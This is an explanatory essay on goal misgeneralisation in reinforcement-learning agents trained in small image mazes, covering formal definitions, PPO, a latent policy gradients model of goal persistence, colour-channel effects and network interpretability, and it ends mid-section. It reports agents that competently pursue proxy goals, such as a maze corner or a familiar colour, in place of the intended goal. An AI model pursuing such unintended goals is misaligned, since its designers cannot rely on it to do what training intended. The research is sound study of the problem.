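# How far results from reinforcement-learning agents trained in one image-based environment generalise, and the case for testing on non-image states

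## What the experiments measure: agents, observations and generalisation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers have used it to train video game players, robot controllers and, more recently, language models. An agent in use rarely meets exactly the situations it met in training, so many studies examine whether it still performs well in new ones and what goal it pursues there. Much of this work relies on small visual games in which the agent receives an image, moves in four directions and earns a reward for reaching an object. Researchers do not yet know how much of what they have learned from these games holds for agents with other inputs, actions or environments.

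### States and observations

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard formal model. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. A transition rule then gives the next state, sometimes with an element of chance, and a reward function returns a number. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which is the probability of taking action a in state s. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less.

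The maze in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) is a simple example of this setup. The state consists of the positions of the walls, the mouse and the goal. The software accepts 15 actions, but only the four moves have any effect. The reward is sparse, since the agent receives +10 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and nothing otherwise.

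In most experiments the policy never receives the state itself. It receives an observation, which a separate observation function produces from the state. That function is a free choice of the experimenter. Take a maze of five rows and five columns, with a mouse (M), some cheese (C) and seven cells of wall:

```
. . . # C
. # . # .
. # . . .
. # # # .
M . . . .
```

An experimenter could hand this one state to an agent in at least four ways.

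| Observation | What the agent receives | Size |
|---|---|---|
| RGB image | The red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, each from 0 to 255 | 12,288 numbers at 64 × 64 pixels |
| Symbol grid | A 5 × 5 sheet of zeros and ones for each kind of thing: walls, mouse, cheese | 75 digits, nine of them ones |
| Coordinate list | Mouse (5, 1), cheese (1, 5), walls (1, 4), (2, 2), (2, 4), (3, 2), (4, 2), (4, 3), (4, 4) | 18 numbers |
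| Sentence | "The mouse is at the bottom left and the cheese at the top right; walls block the fourth cell of row one, the second and fourth of row two, the second of row three and the middle three of row four." | About 40 words |

All four kinds of observation occur in the literature. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents received 64 × 64 images. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used 15 × 15 symbol grids. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) mostly used pixels, but the state in one of its gridworlds is just two coordinate pairs, one for the agent and one for the goal. The survey by Kirk and colleagues includes text games such as TextWorld among its 55 environments.

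Four moves right and four moves up solve the maze in every version, but the versions differ in the features from which a policy can learn something wrong. In the image, the cheese has a colour and a shape. Neither affects what happens in the maze, yet a policy can come to depend on either. The coordinate list has no colours, but it gives positions directly, so a rule such as "go to row one, column five" is very easy to express.

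### What the network and the algorithm contribute

Many different policies can fit the same training experience. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, describe an inductive bias as whatever leads a learning method to favour one solution over another independently of the data. A fully connected layer of a neural network has a separate weight between every input and every output, and its bias is weak. It could learn just as well if the pixels of all images were scrambled in the same way. A convolutional layer is much more restrictive, because each output depends only on a small patch of the input, such as three pixels by three, and the layer applies the same weights to every patch. This design assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A layer that can detect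 cheese in one corner can therefore detect it in the others without further examples. These assumptions suit images but make little sense for a list of coordinates, where the second and third numbers are adjacent but one is the mouse's column and the other is the cheese's row.

The claim that position matters little needs qualification, because a standard image agent can still tell the top right corner from the rest of the picture and can learn to go there. *Grid-to-Graph* (Jiang, Minervini and colleagues, 2021) points out that information needs about N convolutional layers to travel N cells when the patches shift one cell at a time. Shallow networks therefore rely on fully connected layers at the end to link distant objects, and those layers treat each position separately. The effect is large in the Impala-CNN, a 15-layer image network common in this field. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein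 and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network has 626,256 parameters for a 64 × 64 image, with 84% of them in the one layer that receives the flattened image features. Averaging each feature map to a single number before that layer made the network less sensitive to position. The largest version with this change scored 17% higher on unseen game levels with 35% fewer parameters.

Ordinary convolutional networks also fail badly at converting between pixels and coordinates, according to Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) in *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*. They report that adding input channels that hold each pixel's coordinates solves the problem with perfect generalisation, 150 times faster than ordinary convolution. An image and a coordinate list of the same maze can therefore contain the same facts, yet one can be easier to learn from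 than the other. Symbol grids fall somewhere in between. Abdel Sadek and colleagues fed theirs to a convolutional network of the Impala family, so switching from pixels to symbols does not by itself remove the convolutional bias.

The network supplies a policy, and a training algorithm has to improve it. Most of the studies in this area use proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting experience and learning from it. The agent plays for a fixed number of steps with its current policy. A second learned function, the critic, estimates how much reward each state should still bring, and the algorithm compares what followed each action with that estimate; the difference is the action's advantage, A. It then makes several passes over the recorded steps, raising the probability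 of actions with a positive advantage and lowering the others. Repeated passes over the same data can push a policy much too far, so PPO tracks the ratio r between the new and the old probability of each action and maximises the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ).

With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to make an action that turned out well more likely once its probability has risen by 20%. On seven simulated robot tasks, this version scored 0.82 on average, compared with −0.39 without clipping, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

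PPO does not require images. Schulman and colleagues ran the robot comparison with a small fully connected network and also applied the method to Atari video games. Reward is a more serious constraint. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, the algorithm has very little to learn from until the agent gets there by chance. This is likely to happen in small mazes. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's test mazes, which held two objects, an agent moving at random took 96 steps on average to reach one of them, and a trained agent took about four.

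### Three tests of generalisation

Tests of "generalisation" vary widely in how much they differ from training. The mildest use new levels from the same generator as the training levels. In the usual protocol for Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated video games, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the game's full range of levels. This can show whether the agent has merely memorised its training levels. Researchers often also report the gap between training and test scores, but Kirk and colleagues advise against relying on it alone, since an agent that behaves randomly in both settings has a gap of zero.

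An out-of-distribution test changes something that was fixed during training. Suppose the cheese was in the top right corner of every training maze, and the test puts it in the centre cell. In the maze drawn above, the shortest path to the corner runs along the bottom row and up the right-hand side, without passing through the centre. An agent that goes to the cheese and an agent that goes to the corner would have behaved the same way throughout training, but in this test they go to different cells.

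Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalise this using an intended goal and a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training on it gives no signal against pursuing the proxy perfectly. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount. Whether a level is distinguishing therefore depends on which pair of goals is being compared. Moving the cheese separates "cheese" from "corner", but testing whether the agent recognises cheese by its colour or by its shape would take a different level.

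A different environment, with other rules, inputs or actions, is a larger change still. Kirk and colleagues' formal scheme can treat many changes as new levels, because each level may have its own transition rule, reward and observation function, but it keeps the set of actions fixed. A policy that takes in a picture of a maze and outputs one of four moves cannot run on a robot arm that supplies joint angles and needs motor forces. However, a training method can carry over between two such environments, and so can a finding, such as that agents trained in a certain way tend to pursue a certain kind of proxy. Most of the argument about visual mazes is about whether findings carry over, and good results on new mazes do not settle that. Kirk and colleagues think an algorithm's generalisation probably depends on the type of environment, and that a change which improves it in one setting could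 harm it in another.

### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

An agent can get low reward in an unfamiliar level because of a capability failure or because of goal misgeneralisation. An agent that pushes against a wall until the episode ends has lost its competence, which is a capability failure. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent still acts competently but pursues a different goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and when the cheese was moved, the agents still ran straight to that corner.

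They define goal misgeneralisation as a policy getting low reward in the new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. To make this precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path. Under the first, the agent was pursuing some goal, and they average the path's probability over the possible goals. Under the second, the agent was following a mechanical rule from situations to moves, and they average over such rules. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and the first explanation fits better. They tried the measure in the gridworld with coordinate pairs. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that got stuck after the starting position changed. This test validates the measure but isn't evidence about what PPO tends to learn from coordinates. The calculation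 also quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, where researchers have to infer the goal from behaviour in well-chosen test levels.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the idea to any learning system and add the condition that the model must be capable of the intended goal in the test setting. They provisionally count a model as capable if it would need only a little further tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. In one of their examples, an agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had learned to do so by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed the partner and accumulated negative reward, although it navigated as well as before. When they instead changed only the observation, by turning the agent's view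 upside down, the agent got stuck, which was a capability failure.

The extra condition matters when a test changes what the agent can perceive. If the moved cheese is hard to see against its new background and the agent heads for the corner, Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralisation, because the path is purposeful and the reward is low. Shah and colleagues would call it that only if the agent could quickly learn to reach the cheese there. Otherwise, they would call it a capability failure. The question hardly arises when the agent observes a list of coordinates, because the list includes the cheese's position. Both definitions concern behaviour and do not require the agent to contain a representation of a goal.

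### The dispute

A typical study uses one visual environment, one reward at a goal and four movement actions. For example, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained convolutional agents with PPO on images of 8 × 8 mazes. They list their use of a single architecture, algorithm and domain among the study's limitations. Readers disagree about what such results show beyond that setting.

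One view is that a single controlled visual environment is a sound way to run experiments, because an experimenter can vary the training one piece at a time and find causes that would be hard to isolate in a more complex environment. A second view is that the results are partly about how images are encoded. For example, Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of an apparent preference for colour over shape to the colour channel through which each agent had learned to detect its goal. A third view is that the variety of environments matters more than the type of input, so replacing pixels with coordinates in the same maze would not fix the main weakness, which is the reliance on a single environment.

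## The case for studying one controlled image-based maze

Researchers who favour small, controlled environments usually want to explain how agents learn, and a score on a large collection of games does little to explain that. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) distinguish benchmarking, which ranks algorithms by performance, from scientific testing, which uses controlled experiments to find out how an algorithm works. They surveyed 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, and found benchmarks in 91% and scientific tests in 35%.

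They demonstrate the alternative on a small grid of four rooms, chosen to eliminate confounding factors. One goal is ten steps from the start and gives a reward of 5, and another is 17 steps away and gives 10. Because the grid is small, they could calculate the best possible result from every cell and compare each agent with it. Methods that restarted the agent in rarely visited cells improved its policy across the whole grid, but no method came close to the optimum. A typical benchmark records only the reward earned from the starting cell, which would not have revealed either result.

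Small environments also make it practical to repeat an experiment enough times to get reliable results. Jordan and colleagues ran eight algorithms on 14 classic environments, about 334,000 times for each combination, to see how many runs a trustworthy ranking needs. A common way of computing error bars was unreliable with fewer than 100 random seeds per combination, but many highly cited papers used one, three or five. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) found in *Revisiting Rainbow* that 10 runs on simple control tasks were inconclusive, while 100 runs gave much tighter results with little extra computation. They also broadly reproduced, in small environments, earlier findings about Rainbow, an algorithm known for playing Atari games. This is some evidence that small-scale findings carry over, but it is retrospective, and they admit that revisiting a result is much easier than discovering it.

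Larger environments also have hidden complications. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) points out that popular Atari software libraries differ on whether losing a life ends an episode, and that this setting alone can change an agent's score considerably. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) object to the habit of dismissing experiments in simple environments as too easy, although they doubt that ranking algorithms on small simulations is very useful.

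### Brown and Young's mazes

Brown and Young apply this approach to goals. They wanted to predict which objects an agent would pursue in situations its training did not cover, using only its training history.

Each cell of their 8 × 8 mazes has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent and a goal object start in random free cells, so the agent cannot succeed by learning to go to a fixed place, as an agent could when the cheese was always in the top right corner. The agent sees an RGB image of 128 × 128 pixels, with 16 × 16 pixels for each cell. It receives +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step, and the episode ends after 200 steps if it has not reached the goal. The 12 possible goal objects combine three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring).

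Brown and Young first trained 12 agents, one for each object, for 3 million steps with PPO. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on a different red or black goal. They skipped blue goals in this second stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image and should behave symmetrically. This produced 96 two-stage agents, bringing the total to 108. For the modelling described below, they added 190 agents whose training mazes could also contain a distractor, an object with no effect on reward, which brought the total to 298.

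In the test mazes, each agent faced two objects at once. The objects came in four colours, one of them new (green), and six shapes, two of them new (the circle and the hollow diamond), which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with every pair, about 8.2 million episodes in all. Brown and Young recorded how often each agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

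Doing this at a larger scale would be hard. The 108 agents without distractors needed 324 million training steps in total. According to Castro, a standard training run on a single Atari game takes 50 million steps, so the same number of steps would cover only six or seven Atari runs.

### What the agents preferred

These agents were not trained on what to do when they see two objects, so they might have behaved erratically. To check, Brown and Young scored each object for each agent using the Elo system, which ranks chess players. A lead of 400 points means that the agent should choose the higher-scoring object ten times as often as the other. The scores fit only if the preferences are roughly consistent, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

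Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents' preferences in unfamiliar mazes were therefore consistent enough for one number per object to summarise them. This does not show that the agents plan or represent goals internally, since a network that reacts more strongly to some visual patterns than to others would produce the same kind of ranking. The agents also often ignored the objects, which on average scored below zero, the score that Brown and Young assigned to reaching nothing.

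Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with a given feature and found that shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the colour preference that Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated. Agents trained on a cross valued crosses especially highly. Training on a black object did least to make agents value its colour, which is also the colour of the maze walls. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red things. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on red diamonds that strongly preferred red things and valued diamonds only slightly.

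Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. One agent, trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses, still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds afterwards, even though the second stage never rewarded either. Across all the two-stage agents without distractors, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in otherwise matching agents that never trained on it.

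Earlier learning could also interfere with new learning. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone, and its preference for red grew stronger instead. The order of training therefore mattered when two goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

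The controlled setting is most useful for comparing agents whose histories differ in only one respect. To show that a shared colour holds back the learning of a new shape, an experimenter needs a second agent whose history is the same except for that colour. In these mazes, the experimenter can produce one just by changing the colour in the first stage, but most commercial video games don't allow an equivalent change.

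### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model called latent policy gradients. It replaces the trained networks' 4.8 million weights with ten hidden, or latent, variables and simulates how training would change those variables.

Each object is described by a list φ with ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1 and the rest are 0. The latent variables form another list, w, which changes during training. A matrix S, which stays fixed, converts w into a value for each feature. The value of an object is

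v = φ·Sw,

which is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ),

the logistic function of v. With two objects a and b, the probability of reaching a is eᵛᵃ / (eᵛᵃ + eᵛᵇ + 1), where va and vb are their values and the 1 stands for reaching neither.

Simulated training adjusts w to increase

J = P + τh(P), where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P).

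The first term rewards reaching the goal and, on its own, would increase v without limit. The second term is the entropy of the choice, which is highest when P is one half, and it limits v. The number τ sets how strongly the entropy term limits v, and therefore how reliably the simulated agent ends up pursuing its goal.

The direction of the update follows from the chain rule. The derivative of h is log((1 − P)/P), and the definition of P makes this equal to −v. So J changes with P at the rate 1 − τv. P changes with v at the rate P(1 − P), and v changes with w in the direction Sᵀφ. Multiplying the three gives

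∇J = (1 − τv) · P(1 − P) · Sᵀφ.

Everything before Sᵀφ is a single number, so training on a goal can only move w along that direction. Because P(1 − P) is always positive, w stops moving only when v reaches 1/τ.

There is a simple geometric way to see this. All the values of w that satisfy φ·Sw = 1/τ form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in ten dimensions, and Sᵀφ is perpendicular to it. Training therefore takes w to the nearest point on the hyperplane, which is to say that it projects w onto it:

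new w = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ.

A second stage starts from this new w and projects it onto the hyperplane of the second goal. (If the training mazes contain a distractor, the update has another component that moves w away from the distractor's features, and the projection formula no longer holds exactly.)

The size of the step depends on the shortfall, 1/τ − φ·Sw. If the agent's existing values already make the new goal attractive, the shortfall is small and the agent learns little. Brown and Young note that this update closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of Pavlovian conditioning, which predicts blocking, where an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

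### A worked example

Suppose there are only four features, in the order red, black, cross and ring. Let S be a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 2 and 2, so shapes count more than colours. Let τ be 0.2, which makes the target value 1/τ = 5, and let w start at zero.

A red cross has φ = (1, 0, 1, 0), so Sᵀφ = (1, 0, 2, 0), with a squared length of 1 + 4 = 5. The shortfall is also 5, so the step adds 5/5 = 1 times this vector to w, which becomes (1, 0, 2, 0). Multiplying by S gives red a value of 1 and cross a value of 4. The cross's value is four times the colour's, although its entry in S is only twice as large, because S affects both how fast w changes and how much w contributes to the value.

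The agent now has preferences about objects it has never seen. In a maze with a black cross worth 4 and a red ring worth 1, the model predicts that the agent will go to the cross about 94% of the time and to the ring about 5%.

Next, the agent trains on black crosses. A black cross is already worth 4, so the shortfall is only 1, and the step is one fifth of (0, 1, 2, 0). The new w is (1, 0.2, 2.4, 0). Black now has a value of 0.2, whereas it would be 1 if the agent had trained only on black crosses.

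| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.2 | 1 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Both goals at once | 0.56 | 0.56 | 4.44 | 0 |

The third row reproduces the main findings about two-stage training. Red keeps its value although the second stage never rewards it, the shared cross becomes more valuable, and black gains little. A red cross is worth 5.8 and a black cross 5, so the model predicts that the agent will choose the red cross about 69% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded only black crosses. Training on goals that share no features, such as a red cross and a black ring, gives the same result in either order because the two updates are perpendicular. Agents trained on such goals likewise show no strong order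 effects.

The real model has a full matrix, in which training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another, an effect that Brown and Young call feature confusion. They fitted 57 numbers, comprising the matrix, τ and a starting value for w, to the behaviour of all 298 agents together. The fitted τ was 0.698, which implies that an agent alone with its training goal reaches it about 81% of the time. With the fitted numbers, and the starting value set to zero for simplicity, the projection formula gives cross a value of 0.97 after training on red crosses alone, but 0.36 if the agent trained on red diamonds first. The value of red rises from 0.47 to 1.07. The actual agents with these two histories showed the same pattern.

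### The models that did worse

Brown and Young compared their model with four alternatives and with a uniform guess that assigns equal probability to reaching each object and to reaching neither. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities and is zero for a perfect prediction. For the last column of the table, they fitted each model to agents with one training stage and used it to predict the behaviour of agents with two.

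| Model | What it assumes | Loss on all agents | Loss on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | Stages act in order and features can be confused | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Simultaneous | The order of stages is irrelevant | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Quadratic | Pairs of features have values too, but there is no confusion | 0.1605 | 0.2009 |
| Diagonal S | There is no confusion between features | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
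| Memoryless | Only the last stage counts | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Uniform guess | All three outcomes are equally likely | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

Ignoring the first stage raised the loss on all agents the most, by 35%. Leaving out feature confusion raised it by 17%. The quadratic model did 6% worse than latent policy gradients, despite having ten more adjustable parameters.

The model did only 1% worse when it ignored the order of training, which is surprising given how strongly order affected some agents. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for little of the overall variation, and that their model may not yet capture them fully. One reason for the small difference is that only 40 of the 108 agents without distractors had the kind of history in which order clearly matters. Of the rest, 12 had one stage, 8 trained on the same goal twice and 48 trained on two goals with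 no feature in common. Even for the 40, the model that ignores order gets the most important values nearly right. In the worked example, training on both goals at once makes the cross worth 4.44 instead of 4.8. The error mainly affects choices between red and black, which are worth much less.

The last column is a cleaner test of order. Order makes no difference for an agent with one stage, so the simultaneous model and latent policy gradients are identical during fitting and differ only in how they combine stages when making predictions. Ignoring order raised the loss by 9% in this test. The memoryless model, which is also identical during fitting, had a 43% higher loss. The evidence that first goals persist is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this particular account of order.

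### Looking inside a maze network

A simple environment also makes it easier to study an agent's network directly. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese near the top right corner. They started with about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose at some point between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a statistical model that used only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner. The agent's choice of goal therefore depended partly on the layout of the maze.

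About halfway through the network, the image has become 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active at the location of the cheese. To test whether the agent used them, they replaced the values in these channels with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage to a high value also often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, though some places were hard to reach this way. Experiments like these depend on being able to match a position in the network to a position in the maze, and to see easily where the agent is heading.

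A later project shows how specific such findings can be. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, applies the same approach to Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects up to three coloured keys in a fixed order before reaching a gem. The thesis defends close study of one environment and one architecture as a source of insight even before anyone knows whether the results replicate. The Heist agent used the same channels for every key and the gem, at different levels of activity, rather than separate channels for each target. Adding a constant to all the activity in one layer changed the agent's first choice from the blue key, which it normally took 93% of the time, to the green key in up to 94% of cases. The difference from the cheese maze may be due to having several goals instead of one, or to the network,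 which had five convolutional layers instead of 15.

### How much the limits matter

Brown and Young defend their toy setting by arguing that a theory of how training shapes goals needs conditions in which an experimenter can vary the training systematically. This argument is convincing for claims about what happens within these mazes. Brown and Young also list several limits.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. This is a weakness because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that retraining an agent in exactly the same way with a different seed can change its preferences. The agent that moved from red diamonds to red crosses might have turned out differently on another run. The ranking of features after one stage of training also rests on few agents, with the figure for each shape averaged over three and the figure for each colour over four. Brown and Young reply that the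 many combinations of colours and shapes serve much the same purpose as repeated runs. That is partly true, but the 96 two-stage agents without distractors started as copies of 12 networks, so any accident in training one of the 12 affects eight more agents.

A better reason to think that the main patterns are not accidents is that latent policy gradients, which uses an agent's training history but not its seed, identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. The figure falls to 79.0% without the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. This accuracy would be impossible if the seed decided most preferences.

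The assumption that values add up over features is easier to assess, because Brown and Young calculated the lowest loss that each type of model could achieve. If each agent has its own freely chosen score for every object, that loss is 0.0921. It rises to 0.1247 if each agent has a freely chosen value for every feature and an object's value must be the sum of its features' values. Latent policy gradients has to predict those feature values from the training history, and its loss is 0.1513. More than half of its loss above 0.0921 therefore comes from assuming that values add up, and the rest comes from imperfect predictions of the feature values, including any differences between seeds.

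The quadratic model allows a combination such as "red cross" to have a value of its own, but Brown and Young removed feature confusion from it to limit the number of adjustable quantities. Its poor showing is therefore weak evidence for addition. Its loss was 9% lower than that of the diagonal model, which also lacks confusion, so combinations do seem to matter, and a model with both combinations and confusion might do better than a model with only one. Addition may also work unusually well here because the experimenters built every object from one colour and one shape. Castro warns about this kind of experimenter bias and prefers environments that people designed for other purposes, such as commercial games.

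The remaining limits are harder to assess from inside the study, which used one architecture, one algorithm and one domain, with the same reward and four moves throughout. Brown and Young trained agents on at most two goals in sequence, and they mention research suggesting that much longer training could make both early goals and the more noticeable features less important. Jordan and colleagues make the general case for simple environments but still want benchmarks afterwards to check that an idea works outside the controlled experiment, and nobody has yet run that check for latent policy gradients.

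Some of the findings are more likely to survive such a check than others. Persistence and inhibition resemble effects that researchers have seen in other neural networks, such as gradient starvation, in which features that are easy to learn dominate the updates and prevent the network from learning the rest. The projection formula contains no term for pixels or convolutional layers, and Brown and Young consider the method independent of architecture. The numbers in S are less likely to survive, because they depend on which features this network learned quickly and which it confused, given objects 16 pixels wide and walls the same colour as some of the goals. Brown and Young attribute the priority of shape over colour to the inductive bias of convolutional networks.

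## The case that image results depend on how the image is encoded

Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Four years earlier, Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar maze, also using a convolutional network trained with PPO. If such a basic result can reverse between two similar mazes, it may depend more on how the experimenters drew the mazes than on how agents learn goals.

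The goal in the earlier experiment was a yellow diagonal line in a random place in each maze. For the test, Langosco and colleagues replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Both colour and shape had identified the goal during training, and the agent seemed to have learned the colour. Langosco and colleagues suggested that more varied training or a different inductive bias might be necessary for agents to generalise as intended.

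Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents to find out where this preference came from. Their study is the best evidence that images can partly account for an apparent finding about goals.

### Lines that disappeared

The first problem was that the agent often could not see the red line. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels, and the software shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. The mazes had up to 25 × 25 cells, so a cell in the largest ones was only two or three pixels wide after shrinking. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked 100 random levels and found that the line vanished in about half of them, and the gem in only about a fifth. Objects that remained visible were one to four coloured pixels, enough to show a colour but hardly a shape. The gem and the original line were also slightly different yellows, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

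If the gem is visible in 80% of levels and the line in 50%, an agent with no preference between them would reach the gem about 65% of the time. This rough estimate assumes that the agent goes to the visible object when there is only one and otherwise picks at random. The missing lines could therefore explain part of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the maze to remove these flaws. It was always 5 × 5 cells, each about 13 pixels wide. They redrew the line and the gem in pure colours, with each of the three colour channels either fully on or fully off. They also removed dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent now took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the preference did not depend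 on invisible lines.

### One hundred agents that differ only by chance

They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. An agent on its way to one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. When they made the second object invisible, an agent still stepped on it first about 20% of the time, so they treated an agent that chose an object in 80% of runs as fully preferring it.

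Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then retested the same agents with a green line in place of the red one. Many now preferred the line, others still preferred the gem, and most remained competent. With a blue line, some agents were no longer competent.

A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain this. The lines are red and green, so an agent that seeks yellow objects should ignore both equally.

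Their proposed explanation is that the agents learned to detect the goal through a particular colour channel. A network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one channel each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue, so an agent trained on a yellow line can find it through either the red or the green channel and earn the same reward. How the test objects look to an agent against a black background then depends on which channel it uses.

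| Channel the agent relies on | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both objects are visible | Only the gem is visible |
| Green | Only the gem is visible | Both objects are visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel goes to the gem in the first test because it cannot see the red line. This looks like a preference for colour. In the second test, the same agent can see both objects and may choose the one with the familiar shape, which looks like a preference for shape.

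On this account, the agents must also have learned something about shape. An agent that looked only for brightness in the green channel would have no reason to prefer a green line to a yellow gem, yet many agents did. Neither "colour over shape" nor "colour only" is therefore a good description of what they learned.

The original mazes had textured backgrounds, whose colours were unevenly distributed across the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why the red and green lines gave such different results. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between the two lines, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

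If the choice of channel drives the preference for the gem, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also tend to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They did, with an R² of 0.56, so differences in the first preference account for 56% of the variation in the second. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer fit. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have prioritised shape over colour. The evidence supports the channel explanation well as a major cause, but much of the variation must come from something else.

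Another experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. They expected these agents to generalise as intended because the agents had no choice of channel. But when given a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why. In another of their tests, agents trained on red lines seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they treated them as walls. A yellow line is partly green, so avoiding green could have led some agents to the gem. If so, a channel can affect behaviour even when the agent never needed it to find the goal.

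### Rare agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which shows up in all three channels and so gives agents more ways to learn the same task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair.

Some agents behaved in ways that were rare or unique in the group. Agent 439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Agent 2875 did worse than random movement when both lines used a single channel, but strongly favoured purple lines. Two agents did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Agent 2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test.

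A search through 512 agents and 11 tests will always turn up something unusual, but measurement noise alone does not explain these results. With 1,000 levels per test, the standard error of a preference is at most about 1.6 percentage points. An experimenter who had trained only agent 439 would have reported its strange preference accurately but would have been wrong to think it typical.

The differences between seeds are a separate problem from how the image is encoded. The image provided several adequate ways to detect the goal, and chance determined which one each agent learned. Any observation with two equally good cues, even a list of numbers, could create the same underspecification. Replacing the pixels would remove the colour channels, but researchers would still need to train many agents.

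### Why the later maze favoured shape

Brown and Young attribute their result to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, citing research that shows such networks classify images more by shape than by colour. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network and got the opposite result in their maze, so the explanation must also involve something that differs between the two mazes.

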